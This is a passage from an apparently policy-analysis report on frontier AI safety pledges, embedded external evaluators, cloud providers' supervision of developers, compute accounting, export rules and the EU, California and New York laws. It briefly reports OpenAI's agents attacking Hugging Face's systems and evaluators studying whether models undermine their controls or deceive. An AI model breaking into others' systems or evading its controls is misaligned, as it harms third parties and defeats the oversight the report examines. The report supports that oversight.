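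The accord therefore probably had little to do with Anthropic's decision. But Anthropic's pledge may have influenced OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to it. Amodei claims that this happens often and calls it a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

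If Amodei is right, a pledge can have most of its effect on companies that never signed it, which a comparison of signers with non-signers would miss. But Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and in the September case he and Altman may simply have been reacting to the same event, like the twenty invented developers whose customers all began asking for frameworks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links Altman's promise to the details that had emerged about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Amodei gave that attack as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down.

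Whatever the cause, practice has changed substantially. Around the time of the Seoul summit, a post on the forum LessWrong was titled *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. A commenter from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote that the organisation wanted to test models before release but had to rely on each laboratory to arrange it. SecureBio now works with Anthropic as an evaluator. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so that kind of test could not have caught it.

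### What the evaluators can see and publish

How much this changes depends on the terms of access, which are fairly generous at Anthropic. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the six METR employees have company laptops and desks, and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes but can require METR to remove information in set categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

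The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR would not have published that if it only wanted to please Anthropic, so the arrangement seems to allow real disagreement.

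The supporting evidence is harder to judge from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, since a report that sped up the race would defeat its own purpose. But the removal also means that readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check how METR reached it.

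OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

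Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. None can read the company's internal chat, where an evaluator might learn what staff are worried about. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

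OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The first point is fair, and a pilot is a sensible way to find out which restrictions are necessary. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

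But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which he thinks is plausibly true, but did not mention the stronger promise Altman had made two weeks before the accord. He hopes the pilot is a step towards fuller access. If it isn't, the accord may have made things slightly worse at OpenAI by giving the company an easier standard to meet than the one Altman had already accepted.

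### The other signatories, Microsoft and Amazon

The accord could matter more to four of its signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which do not appear to have promised outsiders access comparable to what Amodei or Altman promised. Stan reported a year-end deadline for hiring an auditor, which suggests that at least some of the four had not yet hired one.

The December meeting that set the deadline was itself an effect of the accord. A company that had only issued a press statement would not have had to meet with officials and choose a date. If Google and Meta hire auditors in the last weeks of December and let them examine training, it will be much easier to credit the accord for that than for METR's desks at Anthropic.

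There is less evidence on board committees, because the companies only aim to hold a meeting by the end of January. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety and security since 2024, so a January meeting there would be weak evidence that the pledge changed what the company does. A first meeting at a company that previously had no such committee would be stronger evidence, particularly if the committee then delayed something.

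Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither appears to have invited evaluators to work inside the company since September. This is weak evidence that signing made a difference, because Google signed and does not appear to have invited them either. Microsoft had also agreed to let American and British government bodies test its models before the accord existed. Two non-signers are too few for the subtraction in the invented example, and the only two signatories known to have changed their practice had promised to do so beforehand. At most, the comparison shows a selection effect, since a company gives up very little by signing if it already intends to do what the text asks.

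A before-and-after comparison could also credit the accord with decisions that developers would have made without it. On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. This probably cost the company more than hiring an auditor would. If the halt had come in October, supporters of the accord would no doubt have cited it as proof that the accord worked.

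### Promises weakened under competition

If pledges change developers' conduct only while they are easy to keep, the effect should disappear when competition makes them hard to keep. Anthropic's promise to pause is the best test of this because it was specific and would have been very hard to keep. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities.

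For a while the policy seems to have affected what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Following its policy, it released the model with filters that block dangerous questions and with tighter security for the weights. Such filters cost money and annoy some legitimate users, so this is reasonable evidence that the pledge changed the release. That same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against certain sophisticated insiders.

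In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, and that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training. The company also argued that no single developer could provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from a determined government's hackers. Tests were also less clear than the company had hoped, and often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic replaced the commitment with a promise to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

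Kaplan's argument about the race is reasonable. But the race was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors, and people who relied on the pledge had reason to think the company had taken those competitors into account. A promise to pause that lapses when rivals keep going offers little protection, since rivals are likely to keep going in the circumstances where a pause would matter.

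Amodei's September essay fits the same reasoning. He calls for slower progress, but the only step Anthropic commits to taking on its own is letting evaluators in, which gives up little of its lead. Shared limits on the pace of development depend on other companies and governments. He also wants governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's step, so he evidently doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough.

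Other developers have made similar retreats. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. In 2023, it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. In May 2024, as OpenAI was disbanding the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received that much.

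Google is the clearest case among the large cloud providers. After employees protested a Pentagon contract, it promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the list of forbidden uses in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. The promise covered how customers use AI, not whether a model is itself dangerous, but it stood for nearly seven years and probably lost Google some military work.

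Critics objected to these changes, sometimes loudly, and each one presumably hurts a company's reputation a little. That did not stop Anthropic from making such changes, even though it depends more than most developers on its reputation for safety.

### Evidence from the chemical industry

AI pledges are too new and cover too few companies for a good statistical study. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful substitute because thousands of plants reported their toxic releases to the American government every year, whether or not their owners had joined.

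King and Lenox (2000) followed roughly 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, the opposite of the selection effect in the invented example, so a simple comparison of pollution levels would have made the programme look worse than it was. King and Lenox's finding that members improved more slowly mostly avoids this problem because it compares rates of change.

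In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger re-examined the question with more years of data, covering 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. To account for differences between firms that joined Responsible Care and those that didn't, they used characteristics that made a firm more likely to join but should not otherwise have affected how much its plants polluted. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. One possible explanation is that membership gave firms a good reputation with regulators and neighbours, who then watched them less closely.

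The same two researchers reached a much more favourable result on accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about two-thirds. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and stops production, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. It would make sense for a voluntary programme to work better where companies already want the outcome it promotes.

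If this carries over to AI, pledges should do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer, such as a model breaking into a partner's systems or leaking customers' data, than those that mainly threaten outsiders, such as a model helping a stranger make a pathogen. The White House accord covers both. Its signatories may well develop good controls against rogue agents and weak ones against misuse, while reporting on both under the same heading.

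Both pollution studies cover years when Responsible Care did not require outside certification. The industry's trade association later made its members hire auditors to certify their management systems. Research on ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management, suggests that this kind of check can help. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified under ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than the others, even after adjusting for each facility's record and its choice to seek certification. This is encouraging for the accord because ISO 14001 is also fairly weak. Companies hire their own auditors and don't have to publish the results, and the auditors check the management system instead of the pollution.

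The comparison with Responsible Care calls for caution, partly because that programme added to pollution laws that chemical plants already had to obey, while many AI pledges cover matters where the law requires little. Researchers could also measure pollution in tonnes, but nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a model is, which makes it harder to discover that an AI pledge has failed and easier for a company to claim success. AI pledges have the advantage of closer scrutiny, because journalists and rivals watch the handful of developers that train the most capable models, whereas a small chemical firm among more than a thousand could neglect its promises without attracting much notice. The speed of competition probably works against AI pledges, since a three-month delay could lose a developer its market, a risk chemical companies did not face when they installed filters.

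### Pledges attached to investments

No study has isolated the effect of a safety pledge made as part of an investment. Only a few such pledges exist, their terms differ, and most are too recent or too vague for anyone to measure a result.

Even a specific pledge's effect would be hard to isolate, as G42 shows. Within a year of adopting Microsoft's responsible AI policies, the company had also signed the Seoul commitments and worked with SaferAI on its own framework, and it needed to satisfy the American officials who decide on chip exports. If G42 now tests its models more carefully than other developers in the region, the investment agreement may be the reason, but so may any of these other three influences.

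## Whether cloud companies supervise the developers who rent their computers

Microsoft's agreement with G42 requires checks on customers, but cloud companies generally seem to supervise little of what leading developers do. They know roughly how much computing a customer uses, but they promise not to look at the work itself. They also earn a lot of money from the customers they would have to discipline.

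*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should legally require cloud companies to supervise the developers who rent their computers. Governments already give other private companies similar duties. Airlines have to verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks have to look out for money laundering. Cloud companies suit the role because only a few can rent out enough hardware to train a frontier model, and each typically serves several developers. They can also act more precisely than a government that bans chip exports. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, but a cloud company can cut off a customer's access at any time.

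### Four jobs for a host

The proposal gives hosts four functions:

- *Security.* The host protects the buildings, hardware and network, while the developer protects its own accounts and software. Heim and colleagues think a careful host and customer can stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers backed by a government. They suggest stronger security requirements for any data centre that can train a frontier model.
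- *Record keeping.* The host records who used how much computing, and when. If a model later causes harm, investigators can use these records to trace who built it.
- *Verification.* The host checks what a customer tells it. If a developer claims to have trained several small models rather than one large one, the host compares the claim with the pattern of use.
- *Enforcement.* The host refuses, slows or stops the service. A law could, for example, forbid it to supply enough chips for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

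Cloud companies already keep most of the relevant records, and closing a customer's account is routine. Stopping one dangerous model without interrupting the customer's other work is much harder. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that cloud companies could not do this without seeing the customer's code or data.

Even a host that performed all four functions would only be checking whether the developer had met requirements such as reporting a training run or obtaining a licence, not deciding whether a model is safe. Heim and colleagues therefore describe their scheme as a complement to rules for developers. Without such rules, a host would have little to enforce except its own terms.

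### What a host can see

The table shows what hosts normally know about a customer, based on Heim and colleagues' review of several companies' privacy policies and their interviews with six providers.

| Information | Does the host have it? | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Often, for example with a shell company |
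| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer can have used | Hardly |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training | Partly, but the work becomes less efficient |
| How busy each chip is | Some hosts do | How much computing the customer really used | Partly, but the work becomes less efficient |
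| Code, training data, model settings | No | What the customer is building and how it tested it | The host does not see it |

The table omits the customer's purpose because hosts mostly have to rely on what the customer tells them. They can ask what the computers are for, but Egan and Heim note that the answer is hard to verify.

A host can still make an informed guess about whether a customer is training a frontier model, because that work looks different from most other computing. Tens of thousands of chips stay almost constantly busy, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. One system, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT, could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. A commercial data centre would be a harder test, because in such studies the researchers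 mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5% would also be a problem if every false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Hosts could not look at customers' code and data without breaking a promise that attracts many of those customers. Some hosts sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps the host from seeing what a customer is doing. The same technology might eventually make supervision easier by letting a developer prove that it had run a particular safety test without revealing the model or the data. But in 2024 nobody had fully validated this for commercial use.

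### Estimating a customer's training compute

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer achieves 40% of this on average, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The host knows the number of chips, their top speed and the length of the rental from its own bills. It only has to measure or guess the utilisation, which was 40% in this example. The total would be 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% and 4.3 × 10²⁵ at 50%, so a poor guess doesn't change the answer much. Even at 100%, the customer would reach only 8.6 × 10²⁵. The host could be fairly sure that nobody had used these chips alone to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold Microsoft once used for its own tests. The main exception is that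 many chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so the host would need to know which top speed applied.

A law that made hosts count compute would have to specify the counting method as well as the threshold, because the total depends on the speed assumed for each chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That implies each chip can perform about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At the round figure of 10¹⁵ used here, the same rental would come to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

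The estimate is much less informative about what the developer made. It gives a ceiling on the computing any single model received during the rental, but the developer may have trained ten smaller models, or spent the 100 days answering users' questions with a model it already had. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run, because developers experiment and start again. If the rental covered a whole project, the final training run might have used only 0.9 to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the European threshold of 10²⁵. The developer may also have trained part of a larger model and finished it with another host.

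The total doesn't show how dangerous the model is either. A developer that ran every test in its safety framework and one that ran none could receive nearly identical bills. Billing records would probably have looked ordinary while OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What the terms of use forbid

Hosts get most of their power over customers from their terms of use. Microsoft (2025) says that an Acceptable Use Policy and an AI Code of Conduct bind everyone who uses its cloud. Customers must have basic safeguards such as human oversight and access controls, and may not use the services to harm people or organisations. Amazon's July 2021 acceptable use policy bans, among other things, illegal activity, encouraging violence and attacking other people's networks. Amazon may investigate suspected violations and disable the resources involved.

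A developer whose agents broke into another company's servers would probably violate terms like these. But the terms mainly concern harm that customers do with the service. Amazon's policy doesn't require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, publish the results or follow their own safety frameworks, and Microsoft doesn't mention any such requirement when it describes its terms. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could add conditions on safe AI development without waiting for a law. This would be a relatively easy way to extend their safety pledges to their customers.

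Cloud companies sometimes enforce their terms. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because it had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence, and Parler went offline for about a month. But Parler was a small customer, and no large cloud provider appears to have publicly suspended a leading AI developer for unsafe conduct.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

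The best-documented recent case of a cloud company enforcing its terms involves an intelligence agency. In May 2025, after employees and journalists raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of its technology, Microsoft published the findings of a review. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

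On 6 August, The Guardian reported, in a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that a military intelligence unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to Amnesty International, the system held millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, directed by the law firm Covington & Burling, and confirmed that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

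On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening any of the customer's files. They had found evidence that supported parts of the report, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A Reuters article in Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), described this evidence as preliminary. Smith thanked The Guardian, some of whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

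Microsoft deserves some credit for acting against a government customer even though this hurt its business in Israel. But many of the records it relied on in September presumably existed in May, when it found nothing wrong. The main difference was that journalists had since told it what to look for. A host like this can confirm an accusation but is unlikely to discover a violation on its own. If an AI developer secretly skipped a safety test, the host would probably also need a whistleblower or a reporter to find out.

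The withdrawal may also have come too late to stop the surveillance. According to Guardian reporting reproduced by BHRRC, a resource centre on business and human rights, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment. If a customer can take forbidden work to another host, one company's terms offer limited protection. A frontier developer would find it harder to move, since few hosts have tens of thousands of suitable chips to spare.

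This case is only indirect evidence about AI safety, because the customer was not training a frontier model and the harm was surveillance. But it shows that a host can supervise some customers more closely if it wants to. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help beyond its ordinary contract, reviewing each request and refusing some. A host could apply similar scrutiny to the few customers that ask for enough chips to train a frontier model.

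### GPT-4 in India

In another case, the host itself allegedly bypassed a safety check. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve powerful new models before either company released them. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), by Kevin Roose of The New York Times, reports a claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Kokotajlo also said that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4.

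Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some small tests had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), in The Wall Street Journal, adds that nobody had told OpenAI's directors that the approval was missing.

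The tests were small and don't seem to have caused serious harm, but they are a warning about relying on cloud companies to supervise developers. Microsoft wanted to put OpenAI's model into its own products, so it had the same reason to hurry as OpenAI. The joint board had members from both companies but depended on the companies to submit each model for review. Nobody outside the two companies had the power to object, and the public learned of the lapse about a year and a half later, from a former employee.

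### Contracts and shareholdings

The financial ties between hosts and developers have grown much larger since those tests. When OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, worth around $135 billion at the time, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The following month, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in return. OpenAI also had a contract with Oracle for about $300 billion over roughly five years, according to press reports. Both developers have continued to raise money and rent computers, so Microsoft's share of OpenAI may have fallen and the contracts have probably grown.

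Suppose Microsoft suspended OpenAI's service for skipping a safety test, and OpenAI's value fell by 10%. At the October 2025 valuation, Microsoft's stake would lose $13.5 billion, and Microsoft would also lose revenue from the service. It might still act if it feared a disaster, since that would hurt its investment far more. For a smaller breach, it would have a strong financial reason to accept OpenAI's explanation.

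Heim and colleagues warn that a host and developer with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, eventually, rules that keep hosts sufficiently independent of the developers they check.

Investing can also give a host more information about a developer. Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's partnership contracts with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, gave the cloud companies some rights to be consulted and access to sensitive technical and business information. A host that owns part of a developer may therefore be able to learn much more than one that only rents out computers, but it also has more to lose from using that information against the developer.

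Microsoft has insisted on outside checks when its own commercial rights were at stake. Some of its rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. The companies' October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim that OpenAI had done so. The companies did not announce a similar panel for safety tests, though they evidently knew how to write independent verification of a model's abilities into a contract and could have done so for dangerous abilities.

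Developers have also spread their work among several hosts. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so each of them sees only part of its computing and knows that Anthropic could shift work elsewhere. The three would have much more power if they acted together, but competitors that jointly refuse to serve a customer may break competition law, and even sharing information about customers could be risky. Egan and Heim therefore recommend that the American authorities publish guidance on what hosts may tell each other, as they did for information about cyberattacks.

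### Know-your-customer rules

A law could reduce these conflicts by requiring every host to make the same checks. Egan and Heim's version, modelled on banking, would apply to any customer whose computing exceeded a threshold. They suggested initially setting it around the level used to train GPT-4. The host would have to identify the company, its directors and its ultimate owners, and ask how the company planned to use the computers. It would then monitor the customer's use and report high-risk cases to the government. Automatic warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would help the host complete its checks before the customer crossed it.

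The history of banking suggests that a legal duty can be nearly as weak as a pledge if nobody enforces it. American banks largely ignored the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade. In 1985 the government imposed a $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston, and reports increased sharply. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid being reported, a practice called structuring.

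AI developers could try something similar by dividing a training run among several hosts. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would be practical for the largest models. They calculated that a developer might need more than ten hosts to stay below the threshold at each one, and few companies can supply that much computing. Dividing the work would also make training slower and more expensive.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any that trained very large AI models. It would not have required the same checks on American customers. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, had called for know-your-customer rules the year before.

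BIS appears never to have finalised the rule. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule relied on two executive orders, a 2021 order on cyberattacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the duty to report AI training. The 2021 order, which Trump had signed, could still serve as the basis for the identity checks.

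BIS has since introduced customer checks through its chip export controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China and Macau. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

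A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get round its restrictions.

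An exporter now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use its advanced chips to provide significant computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the duty also covers chips a data centre already has if it later transfers them to this use. Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

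The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. If the chips in the earlier example reach 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, each scores 16,000, so 750 of them would reach the threshold. Running 750 chips for a hundred days at 40% utilisation would provide only 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below what a frontier model needs. The rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind.

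Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a requirement that data centres, among others, "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including the customers' direct and indirect owners. No cloud company's safety pledge imposes a comparable legally binding duty, although the export licences for Microsoft's data centres in the Emirates carry security conditions.

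However, the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a reckless American developer could keep renting computers without any new checks while a cautious Chinese one lost access. The rule is still useful to advocates of safety supervision, because hosts could adapt their systems for tracing owners and measuring computing use to comply with a safety law. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

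### Privacy, market power and developers with their own computers

Companies rent computers partly because they trust the host not to look inside them. Foreign customers may also fear that the American government will demand any information the host collects. In 2022 the government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. If these fears drove customers to less regulated countries, a law requiring hosts to supervise customers could leave governments knowing less about AI development than before.

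Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme would concern only a handful of companies that spend tens of millions of dollars or more on a project, and would rely mainly on information the host already holds. Hosts could keep most of it to themselves and report a customer only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also want governments to agree on common standards, so that developers gain less by moving. This is a good answer for a scheme limited to frontier models, but not for the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer, however small. The scheme would also seriously limit what hosts can find out, because if they never look at content, they will keep missing violations like the one in the Netherlands.

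Supervision might also make the largest cloud companies more powerful. Small hosts would find compliance harder to afford, and some might stop serving AI developers. A host could also misuse what it learned about a competitor. Google, for example, rents computers to Anthropic while competing with it, and detailed records of a training run could reveal how a rival builds its models.

Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be small, because few hosts can train frontier models and most of those are already large. They add that public standards and free software could reduce the cost for the rest. That still leaves the problem of a host inspecting its competitor. A better solution, which they also discuss, would be for the developer to prove sensitive facts directly to a regulator through confidential computing. The host would then only have to count the chips and check the customer's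 identity.

Some developers have no outside host. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, and Meta and xAI also run their own data centres. A rule that applied only to rented computers would not cover these developers, and might encourage others to build their own data centres.

The proposed remedy is to treat any company with enough computing power as a provider, even if it is its own only customer, so that it can't escape the rules by describing its use as internal. Biden's 2023 order included a version of this, requiring owners of computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, to report their location and capacity. That requirement ended with the order. A government could learn from such reports where the largest training runs could take place, but a company can't act as an independent check on itself. Heim and colleagues therefore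 suggest that the regulator may have to inspect such companies directly.

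## What binding rules add

A regulator can inspect a developer only if a law gives it that power. Among the three main laws on frontier models, only the European Union's clearly gives a regulator the power to test a model. California's and New York's mainly require developers to publish safety policies, follow them and report serious incidents. All three apply to cloud companies that train very large models themselves, but none requires a cloud company to supervise the customers who use its infrastructure.

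### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on any company that supplies general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever the company is based. These models can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model qualifies. Since 2 August 2025, suppliers of new models have had to document how they built and tested them, give technical information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

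The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that its failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including by red-teaming, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers. A developer that rents its hardware can't provide this protection alone, so it needs security guarantees from its host. The Act may therefore change what hosts promise in their contracts, although the legal duty stays with the developer.

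The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model through its normal interface or its source code, and appoint outside experts to help. The Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Alphabet's revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $14 billion.

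Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. That proposal did not postpone the duties on frontier models.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's instruction to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is broad, so a code of practice provides the detail. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

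Developers who sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework, test models during development and before release, and send the AI Office a report on each model before selling it in Europe. They must normally also let independent evaluators test the model. The code defines "without undue delay" by setting deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. A developer has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

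Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Oracle was not on the Commission's initial list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that leaves it still has to comply with the Act and persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which gives companies a practical reason to sign. This arrangement answers one of the main objections to pledges, that a company can drop them when they become expensive, and it keeps the detail in a document that is easier to revise than a statute.

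It only partly answers another objection, that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Signatories still do this, much as they did under the Seoul commitments. The AI Office can tell a company that its limit is too lax, which nobody could do after Seoul, but it would need enough technical confidence to overrule the people who built the model.

### California's and New York's laws

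California was the first American state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and its start date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later training of the same model. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies.

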